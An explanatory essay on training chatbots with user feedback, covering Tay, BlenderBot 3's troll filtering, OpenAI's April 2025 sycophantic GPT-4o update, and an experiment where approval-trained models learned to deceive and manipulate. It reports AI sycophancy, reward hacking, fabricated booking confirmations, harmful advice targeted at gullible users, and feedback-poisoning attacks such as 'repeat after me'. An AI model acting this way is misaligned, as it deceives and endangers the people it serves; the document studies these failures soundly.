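Much of Tay's abuse required no learning, although people often describe the episode as rapid learning, in which Twitter users turned an innocent model into a Nazi in a day. For The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), a reporter searched Tay's tweets, which numbered more than 96,000, and found that many of the nastiest were copies. If a user wrote "repeat after me" followed by any text, Tay would post that text, which requires only the current context.

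Some tweets are harder to explain. During an ordinary conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The user had not asked it to repeat that. The tweet is consistent with three explanations. The reply might have come from the public data that Microsoft used to build Tay, which the company said it had cleaned and filtered. Tay might have stored other users' messages and reused their phrases, or Microsoft's system might have updated the weights during the day.

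A 2019 IEEE Spectrum article, archived by the AI Incident Database, cites the Gervais reply as evidence that Tay "internalized" the trolls' language. Tay may have done so, but one odd reply isn't enough to show it. The article also describes "repeat after me" as a built-in function, though Microsoft never publicly confirmed this.

Reporters at the time disagreed about the mechanism too. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning", while Public Radio Tulsa (2016) described a bot that watched what people said online and repeated their lines. The best clue from inside Microsoft comes from one of Tay's developers, who told BuzzFeed on launch day that "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets" in how she can speak "to you" (quoted in Walker, 2016, in the magazine Reason). That description would fit a bot that saved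 notes on each user just as well as one that updated a model shared by all users.

Tay also contradicted itself. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also posted "i love feminism now". Steady training towards the trolls' opinions should have made it more consistently hostile, so it was probably echoing whatever phrases fitted the latest message.

That is an inference from a handful of tweets. Microsoft has never fully disclosed how much Tay learned from its users. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* collects 28 reports on Tay, including a Wired article that calls it "near-impossible" to determine exactly what went wrong.

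### How BlenderBot 3 asked for feedback

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, on a public website. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters, could search the internet, and saved notes about the person it was talking to. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) mentions Tay as an example of what adversarial users can do. The paper's subtitle describes an agent that "continually" learns, but a first-page footnote explains that training happens in large batches and that "the model is not updated online", so the researchers had time to examine the feedback before using it.

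Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, the site prompted them for a reason: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, and users could answer in their own words.

The developers included these follow-up questions because a thumbs-down alone gave them little idea of what to fix. In a companion study, paid workers talked to an earlier model, BlenderBot 2, and gave several kinds of feedback. The original model gave good responses 33.2% of the time. The best method of training on simple ratings raised this to 37.8%, and training on better answers people suggested raised it to 40.3%. Corrections to the step that had failed, such as a badly chosen search query, raised it to 42.0%, and combining those corrections with ratings raised it to 47.0%.

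Meta also added protections that worked during the conversation and didn't depend on retraining the model. The bot used a safety classifier and a list of keywords to check both the user's message and its own reply, and it changed the subject if either looked unsafe. It also had prepared answers for topics such as self-harm and covid.

Before chatting, users accepted terms that allowed Meta to release selected conversations for research, and they could untick a box to keep a conversation out. Xu, Ju and colleagues released about 5.9 million messages and 154,000 pieces of feedback with *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), after taking steps to remove identifying details. They also included paid workers' judgements of about 23,000 messages. Academic researchers had no access to comparable data from commercial chatbots, so the release let outsiders study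 real feedback, some of it hostile.

### What the public sent

Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Although 31% of users rated something, only about 4% of the bot's messages received a rating. They classed about 26% of conversations as adversarial because the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages, a cutoff they admit is rather arbitrary. In those conversations, paid workers judged 23.0% of the human messages inappropriate, compared with 2.4% of the bot's.

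Publicity seems to have mattered a great deal. The small number of users Meta recruited through advertisements before the launch were much less hostile. After the press coverage, many people wanted to argue about politics, Meta or its chief executive. Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident before Tay's launch, so what happened to Tay may also have depended as much on its audience as on its design.

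The ratings were noisy even when people were civil. Paid workers approved of 89.7% of the messages that users had liked and 82.5% of those that nobody had rated, so a like was some evidence that a message was good. But the workers also approved of 53.2% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical. Some of those users were probably careless or malicious, but others may have understood their own requests better than the workers did.

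In hostile conversations, the workers approved of 80.9% of the messages that users had liked, 76.6% of the unrated ones, and 35.6% of those marked off topic. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of this feedback was genuine. A person can insult a chatbot and still be right that it ignored the question, so a developer who discards every abusive conversation loses good evidence of where the model fails.

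### BlenderBot 3x

To retrain the chatbot, Xu and colleagues first built a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would call a response good or bad. They tried several sources of training data and tested each version on messages that three paid workers had rated the same way. Trained on users' 94,428 ratings, the classifier was right 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%. Trained instead on 22,928 judgements from paid workers, it was right 88.8% of the time. The test favours the paid workers, since it uses their judgements as the correct answers. Even so, adding users' ratings to the much smaller set of paid judgements raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, to 89.2%.

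The reward model could then label the many logged responses that nobody had rated. Training made the good responses more probable. For the bad ones, the researchers used a method called Cringe loss, which lowers the probability of each word or word fragment relative to a likely alternative from the model's own predictions. The retrained model then generated new responses, the reward model labelled them, and training continued. Three rounds of this produced BlenderBot 3x.

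| Measure | BlenderBot 3 | BlenderBot 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses, according to paid workers | 85.3% | 94.4% |
| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Off topic | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Messages that users gave a thumbs-up | 2.12% | 3.47% |
| Messages that users gave a thumbs-down | 1.63% | 1.40% |

The share of responses that workers rated bad fell from about one in seven to one in eighteen. That comparison used 213 conversations whose earlier messages were safe, so it doesn't show how the new model responds to abuse. Ordinary users also preferred BlenderBot 3x, though they complained of nonsense slightly more often (0.52% of messages, up from 0.38%). With so few ratings, that difference may be due to chance.

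Experiments on a smaller version, with 3 billion parameters, indicate that the improvement came from using the reward model to label the data. When Xu and colleagues trained the smaller version to imitate what users had written, its average score from the reward model fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training directly on users' ratings raised the score only to 85.1%, and the responses became less similar to ones that experts had written. When the reward model labelled the data instead, the score rose to 90.4%. That score is partly circular, because the same reward model labelled the data and scored the responses, but the responses also became more similar to the experts' responses.

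Training on the reward model's labels improved the bot's average response but did not fix the rare, serious problem of unsafe ones, which required targeted data. In the most hostile test conversations, the original small model gave safe responses 64.2% of the time, and the model trained on those labels did so 59.8% of the time. Adding examples in which the bot declined to continue an unsafe conversation raised the safe-response rate above 99%, but the bot then declined too often in harmless conversations. The researchers corrected this by also training it not to decline when the conversation was safe. The resulting model gave safe responses 99.6% of the time and regained its 90.4% quality score.

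### Why large numbers do not protect a model

Averaging feedback across users mostly cancels out independent mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button at random. It works less well against hostile users because they push the model in the same direction, especially if they have agreed on a target, as some of Tay's did.

People trying to manipulate a chatbot can also choose which subject to target. Suppose a chatbot receives a million ratings, each +1 or −1, and 500 come from people promoting a false claim about an obscure medicine. Those 500 ratings can move the overall average by at most 0.001. But if only 20 honest users have asked about the medicine, and all rated the false claim −1, its average rating is (500 − 20) / 520, or about +0.92. Training raises the probability of a response in a particular situation, so ratings for that situation and similar ones matter far more than the overall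 average. Most subjects attract few ratings, particularly when users rate only one message in 25.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's ratings could plant lasting false claims in a model with 7 billion parameters, although developers commonly assume that having many users will dilute one person's malicious feedback.

### Filtering messages and filtering users

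A developer can try to remove bad feedback before training. Ju, Xu and colleagues compared ways of doing this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), while preparing for BlenderBot's retraining. They trained a classifier to separate safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users. "Helpers" labelled everything correctly, and ordinary "trolls" gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

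The message filter divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to predict the labels in the remaining part. It removes any message whose user gave a different label from the prediction, then repeats the process for each of the other parts. A user filter makes the same predictions but counts how often each user disagrees with them, and removes all messages from users who disagree too often. Ju and colleagues also tried using both filters together.

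Another method gives each message x a combined score:

score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · g

Here f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over that user's other messages, and α is the weight given to the message itself. Suppose α = 0.5 and any label scoring below 0.5 is discarded. A label with f = 0.3 is kept if its author's g is 0.9, since the score is 0.6, but discarded if g is 0.2, since the score is then 0.25.

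The table gives the final classifier's error rates. The last column shows the rates with "gaslight trolls" in place of the ordinary trolls. Gaslight trolls submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise as unsafe, and label them all as safe.

| Filter | Helpers only | Half trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| By message | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 38% |
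| By user, then by message | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Knowing who sent a message helps against ordinary trolls, who tend to offend repeatedly. But removing whole users worked less well than removing single messages, because even these trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly. Using both filters cut the error from 31% to 12%. In a test on 527 human messages from BlenderBot 3's public conversations, combining the two also identified poor messages better than judging each message alone.

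Against gaslight trolls, all four filters did worse than no filter. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of the same difficult kind, so the model had little basis for contradicting the false labels. Ju and colleagues consider this kind of attack realistic. The combined score's formula also lets an attacker build up a high g by rating honestly on most subjects, which makes their occasional false ratings less likely to be filtered out.

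Filtering also throws away sincere feedback. When Ju and colleagues used both filters against ordinary trolls, the filters caught 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of what they removed was bad. When all the users were helpers, everything a filter removed was honest, and most of the filters raised the error rate slightly. Half the users in the troll test were hostile. That share is probably smaller on real services, which would make honest people a larger share of those the filter rejects.

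The people a filter rejects are also unlikely to be a random selection. These filters measure trustworthiness by agreement with a model trained mostly on other people's labels. A pharmacist might keep marking down a popular answer about a drug because the recommended dose has changed, and those ratings would disagree with the model much as a troll's do. Filtering by message would discard the corrections, and filtering by user could discard all the pharmacist's other ratings too. Speakers of a minority dialect could be filtered out in the same way if they found a phrase harmless that most raters considered rude. A stricter threshold removes more attackers but also more of these people.

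A human reviewer can separate some of these cases by looking up the dose. Ju and colleagues suggest that trusted users might settle disputes, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandalism, but they did not test this idea. They also did not test repeated rounds of training, where a filter's mistakes could affect the next model, which could in turn affect the next filter. Even a filter that caught every troll would let through sincere approval of bad answers.

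## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: thumbs-up data as a training reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Users' sincere approval probably contributed, because OpenAI had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

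OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. Its follow-up on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains and tests an update and where that process failed.

### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did little to publicize it beyond a post on X by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

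Users noticed the change at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The exchange appears in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Other replies were more alarming. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully" (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025).

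By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. Late that night, as a quick remedy, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts in the context at the start of every conversation. On Monday the company began returning ChatGPT to an earlier checkpoint, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that all free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would follow.

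The earlier version had problems too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it dated from late March, and staff called it GG. Altman had just complained that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than the versions before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Restoring a checkpoint brings back all of a model's old behaviour at once, so the company could not return to the model's February tone and keep its March coding skills.

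Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The withdrawn version was in general use for only about four days, so it probably explains few of them.

### How several rewards become one

OpenAI trains its updates in two main steps. It first takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it to imitate good responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

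The outcome depends on how much each signal counts. OpenAI has not published its formula, but a weighted average shows the principle:

R = (1 − w) · P + w · A

P is the primary reward, A is users' approval, and w is the share of the weight given to approval. As with BlenderBot 3x, a developer would normally use a reward model to predict A for new responses.

In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

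| Approval's share of the weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than the candid one on the primary reward and 0.5 higher on approval. It therefore scores higher overall once w exceeds 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. The candid answer still leads by 0.2 on the primary reward, but that lead now carries less weight. OpenAI similarly believes that the changes in the April update together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy.

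Near the threshold, a small change in the reward weights can cause a large change in behaviour, because training favours whichever answer scores higher, even by 0.01. The threshold also differs from question to question. If the user had asked about a poem, the primary reward might have scored the flattering answer at 0.75, since there is less to get wrong. The flattering answer would then win with only 9% of the weight on approval. A developer could therefore test the model on factual questions, find no problem, and still release a model that praises every poem it is shown.

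OpenAI does not blame the ratings alone. The update also included newer data and changes to memory, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" once they were combined. To see how this could happen in the example, suppose that two changes each move 15% of the weight from the primary reward to signals that favour agreeable answers. With either change alone, the candid answer wins 0.74 to 0.645, so a team testing them one at a time would have approved both. With both changes, the candid answer loses 0.68 to 0.69.

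OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Another possible cause is the system message that launched with the update, which Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design, wrote on X had unintended effects (quoted by Georgetown Law). Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams blamed too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI has not published a test that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

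### Why the checks missed it

Before a release, OpenAI ran a candidate model through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and general chat. The April update did well on them. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful output, whereas sycophancy mostly harms people who ask in good faith. No release test tracked sycophancy, even though models were supposed to avoid it under the Model Spec and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

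The update also passed an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. OpenAI counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the product. These measures largely repeated the new training reward. In the invented example, the flattering answer beats the candid one by 0.9 to 0.4 on approval, so an A/B test that counts approval would favour the flattering model without showing what it had lost. Testing more users would only have measured their preference more precisely. For BlenderBot 3x, Meta had a second measure from paid workers, which could have differed from users' likes.

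Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The public's reaction is surprising given these results, but the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the average user may have continued to like HH. People online could also compare their replies, and a compliment is harder to believe when the model has also praised the idea of a soggy cereal cafe.

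Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The two accounts are compatible only if "flagged" refers to a formal test result. Managers chose to rely on users' reactions over the experts' impressions, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

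### Bad weights or a bad target?

OpenAI blames the incident on poor weighting and testing, and still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Several outside observers also blame the process. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post on OpenAI's second statement, Willison writes that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, blames lapses in quality control.

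Georgetown Law's brief puts more of the blame on the training target. Companies want to make products that people enjoy, and making a chatbot agreeable is one way to do that. The brief calls the outcome reward hacking because the model learned to please the customer immediately, whether or not this helped. It cites a 2023 study in which Anthropic researchers used 266 common misconceptions to test models that predict human preferences. Those models often rated a convincingly written answer that affirmed the misconception above an accurate one. The brief also lists OpenAI's cuts to safety staff and testing time over the previous year, but it doesn't show that they affected this release.

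A user who believes a false answer has no reason to mark it down, so ratings are least informative where the user knows least. No choice of weights can remove this limitation. Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo warned in Fortune (2025) that sycophancy can reinforce mistaken beliefs about health or money, and said that a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

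The history of GPT-4o supports part of each view. Too much weight on approval explains the sudden change in April well, but it is a poorer explanation for the March version, which Altman also found too sycophantic and which OpenAI released before adding the new signal. Other rewards must already have favoured agreeable answers, or OpenAI must have used the ratings in some other way. OpenAI's statements leave this unclear, because the first describes thumbs-up data as a normal part of teaching its models and the second calls the signal an addition. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first time the company had used the ratings in this way, after collecting them for about two years. Reducing the weight on approval could undo the April change, but would probably leave the milder sycophancy of March. Researchers need a controlled experiment in which approval is the only reward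 to separate its effect from other causes.

### OpenAI's promises

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to revise how it collected and used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality. In the second, it said that it would:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- block a release over problems with behaviour, even if the A/B results looked good
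- give more weight to experts' impressions
- let volunteers try some updates early
- announce even subtle changes, with their known limitations

The promise about long-term satisfaction is the hardest to assess because OpenAI did not define the term. The company wrote that August, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. But people may also return for the praise, and HH had done well on daily return. Knox and Stone's circling agents showed that a longer horizon does not solve the problem by itself.

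OpenAI had other evidence that heavy use can be a bad sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This makes frequent use a doubtful measure of benefit, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because loneliness may have led some of them to use it more.

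### Scoring sycophancy directly

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with its next main model in August, describes a more direct remedy. OpenAI had found that system prompts are easy to change but influence a model less than training does. For GPT-5, it therefore scored responses for sycophancy and used that score as a reward in training. In the invented example with 40% of the weight on approval, the flattering answer scores 0.72 and the candid answer 0.64, so penalizing the flattering answer by more than 0.08 for sycophancy would make the candid answer score higher again.

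On a fixed set of conversations likely to provoke sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

These are large improvements, and the A/B figures are stronger evidence because they come from real conversations. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scoring method for training and testing. If it did, the results could overstate the improvement, because a model can learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects. Georgetown Law had already reported experts' concern that sycophancy could become more skilful and harder to detect.

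OpenAI continued to use user feedback in GPT-5. A program called a router decided which model should answer each question, and OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users' preferences and their switches between models.

### Later releases

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. It also introduced tests for emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, describes counting undesired replies during A/B tests as well. This addresses the weakness of the April test because the counts can reveal a problem even in a version that users prefer.

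The new measurements are imprecise, however, because undesired replies are rare and A/B tests are small. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a test with 10,000 users, that would be 15 people. If a new version raised the rate by a fifth, there would be about 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The fixed tests are more sensitive, but someone still has to act on the results. On difficult conversations about emotional reliance, 94.5% of GPT-5.1 Instant's responses were acceptable, compared with 98.6% for the October version and 68.8% for the August one. OpenAI had promised to block releases over behaviour, but evidently allowed a small decline. It released the model and said it was investigating.

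OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Some users had found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company did start announcing small updates and continued to act on users' preferences. In January 2026 it reduced one model's thinking time because users preferred faster responses. In March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, with a tone and conversational flow that "directly reflects user feedback". Thirteen days later it announced an update to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…". The notes don't explain where the teasers came from. A reward based on use could favour them because they encourage people to continue a conversation, but this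 is speculation. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes a safer use of feedback. OpenAI tested the new model on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. A second language model with web access checked the new answers, so user approval did not determine which answers counted as correct. OpenAI also tested for emotional reliance using long conversations between the model and simulated users, and found no statistically significant decline in performance from the previous version.

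Neither the GPT-5.1 card nor the GPT-5.5 Instant card lists a separate sycophancy score in its safety results, so they don't show whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted. Independent tests can help, but they tend to cover older models. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports on research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots rejected an obvious falsehood at first, then agreed with it after users repeated it for a few turns. The University of Cincinnati said in November 2026 that AI companies had made substantial changes since that study.

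## An experiment in training on simulated users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published five months before OpenAI's April 2025 update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots with user approval as the only reward. Their main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small even then at 8 billion parameters. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first gave sensible answers in nearly every case. By the end of training, it was telling a recovering addict to take heroin before a stressful evening at work.

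In another run, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and give them harmful replies, while still giving everyone else good advice.

### The training cycle

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and no run used the same one twice. In each round, the current version of the chatbot replied to a batch of these situations. The model playing the user then rated each reply on a scale of 1 to 10 from that user's point of view.

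The researchers turned these scores into binary ratings by labelling the top sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down. They ignored the rest. They trained the chatbot on these labels and used the new version to generate the next round of conversations, so the data was always on-policy. When the scores stopped rising, they kept the checkpoint with the highest score, as a company probably would.

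The conversations took place in four settings:

- **Therapy talk:** A user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence. The chatbot also sees notes on the user's history and character, like those a memory feature might supply.
- **Booking:** A user wants a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or ticket. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user cannot see.
- **Risky actions:** An undecided user asks whether to do something harmful, such as skip a dose of medication. A user who goes ahead has a good experience and tends to rate the chatbot's next reply higher.
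- **Politics:** A user asks a question whose wording reveals their ideology.

The simulated users' preferences came from their instructions. In the main therapy runs, for example, a user with a spending problem "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The instructions for booking users included "The user doesn't like errors." The experiment therefore can't show how many real people reward bad answers, only what training does with the ratings of any who do.

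### KTO: learning from single ratings

Many methods of training on preferences need someone to compare two answers to the same question, but a thumbs-up rates only one answer. *KTO* (2024), by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method designed for this kind of data. In their experiments, it matched or outperformed methods that use pairs of answers. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

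KTO compares the policy π with a reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model. For a reply y in context x, it first calculates how much more or less probable the reply has become:

d = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Training then tries to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a related training method, gives the loss for a single reply in this form:

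- after a thumbs-up: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(d − z₀)))
- after a thumbs-down: λ_U · σ(β(d − z₀))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer compensate for having many more ratings of one kind than the other. The setting β controls how strongly the loss reacts to a change in probability. The reference point z₀ measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the frozen copy. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which adapts KTO to programming, defines z₀ as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the frozen copy. This is the average of d over the policy's own replies.

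Suppose a reply had a probability of 0.10 under the frozen copy. If the two weights and β are all 1 and z₀ is 0, the loss depends on the reply's new probability as follows.

| New probability | Loss after a thumbs-up | Loss after a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Training makes liked replies more probable and disliked replies less probable, with diminishing returns. Doubling a liked reply's probability from 0.10 to 0.20 cuts the loss by 0.17, and doubling it again cuts the loss by 0.13. The loss depends on how a reply's gain compares with the reference point, z₀. If z₀ were 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), a liked reply that had doubled in probability would still have a loss of 0.50, because it would have gained no more than the policy's replies had on average. Williams and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the doubling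 from 0.10 to 0.20 would reduce the loss only from 0.50 to 0.48, and the model could move much further from the frozen copy before the returns diminished.

The formula doesn't account for why a user liked a reply. Williams and colleagues attribute their results to the feedback, and treat KTO as a stand-in for whatever method a company might use. They had first tried training the model to imitate the best-rated conversations, which led to similar behaviour but more slowly and less reliably.

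### What the model learned in each setting

The table gives the simulated users' average ratings when all of them rewarded bad behaviour.

| Setting | Before | After | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.3 | 8.6 | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking | 2.9 | 8.3 | To hide that the booking had failed |
| Risky actions | 8.4 | 9.5 | To leave out the dangers |
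| Politics | 6.8 | 9.6 | To agree with extreme opinions |

These numbers measure approval, which the training was meant to raise. To measure harm, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations. For risky actions, they counted how often the simulated user went ahead. Harm rose sharply in all four settings.

In the risky-actions setting, a transplant patient asked about skipping a day of anti-rejection medicine. The chatbot answered, "You know your body best, so trust your gut." In the booking setting, it often invented a confirmation. At other times it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or suggested that the user might not enjoy the trip. In the politics setting, it praised Stalin to a user who asked whether leaders sometimes need to use force.

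The researchers had not been sure this would happen, even with such users, because KTO can only reinforce replies that the model already produces by chance, and a safety-trained model rarely recommends heroin. But some of its replies are slightly more indulgent than others. If those get slightly higher ratings, the next version is more indulgent on average, and its most indulgent replies go further. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

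Some of the behaviour also spread to settings a model had not been trained on. The model trained on risky actions lied about bookings, and its average rating from booking users rose from 2.9 before training to 7.7. But the model trained on bookings got slightly lower ratings in therapy conversations than the original model.

### When 2% of users reward harm

Many people who ask for help with an addiction want help to stop, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for endorsing the harmful behaviour, and the others rewarded it for discouraging the behaviour. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot's advice, and the others as independent. No one told the chatbot what these traits meant for its ratings.

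The researchers then reduced the gameable share to 2%. The resulting model behaved very differently from the one trained only on gameable users.

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with 100% gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The model trained only on gameable users encouraged everyone, and ordinary users hated it, which a company would notice quickly. The model trained with 2% gameable users pleased both groups more than the original model did. Gameable users scored it lower than the model trained only on them, which suggests that it served their wishes less fully, although the researchers' measure of harm to those users hardly depended on their share of the training users.

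In one demonstration, the researchers gave this model two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. His message was the same in both, but the notes about him differed. When the notes described Mateo as open to feedback, the model praised him for recognising the harm and asked about its causes. When they said that he believed the chatbot's advice was infallible, the model told him that his staff and family were "weak and incompetent" and that he should yell at them more often.

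This kind of harm is hard to see in an average. In a population where 2% of users are gameable, the ratings in the table imply that the overall average rose from 6.74 to 7.13. The gameable users account for only 0.04 of that 0.39 increase. A company that tracked the average would see a modest improvement, nearly all of it from people who had received good advice.

The model can do this for the same reason it can learn to be brief only when asked. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. Likewise, 2% of a million rated conversations is 20,000 examples, which may be enough.

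The model can also learn to target users by a cue unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up runs, half the users were gameable. In one run, the notes differed only in the users' favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage harm in people who liked red but not in people who liked blue. It learned this faster than when the notes described users as gullible or independent. In another run, the two groups sent identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It then gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

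That run makes the 2% result look less general. With subtle cues, the model made many mistakes even though half the users were gameable. If only 2% were, a wrong guess would usually lose a good rating from an ordinary user, so training would more strongly favor behaving well when unsure. The researchers showed the model targeting a 2% minority only when the notes contained a clear sign of who was gameable.

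### Safety data and an AI judge

The researchers tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. They first mixed in standard safety data, in which people had compared harmless and harmful answers. This barely helped, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data. One likely reason is that the model could satisfy both the safety data and the users' ratings, since the safety data contained general examples while the ratings rewarded harm in particular situations.

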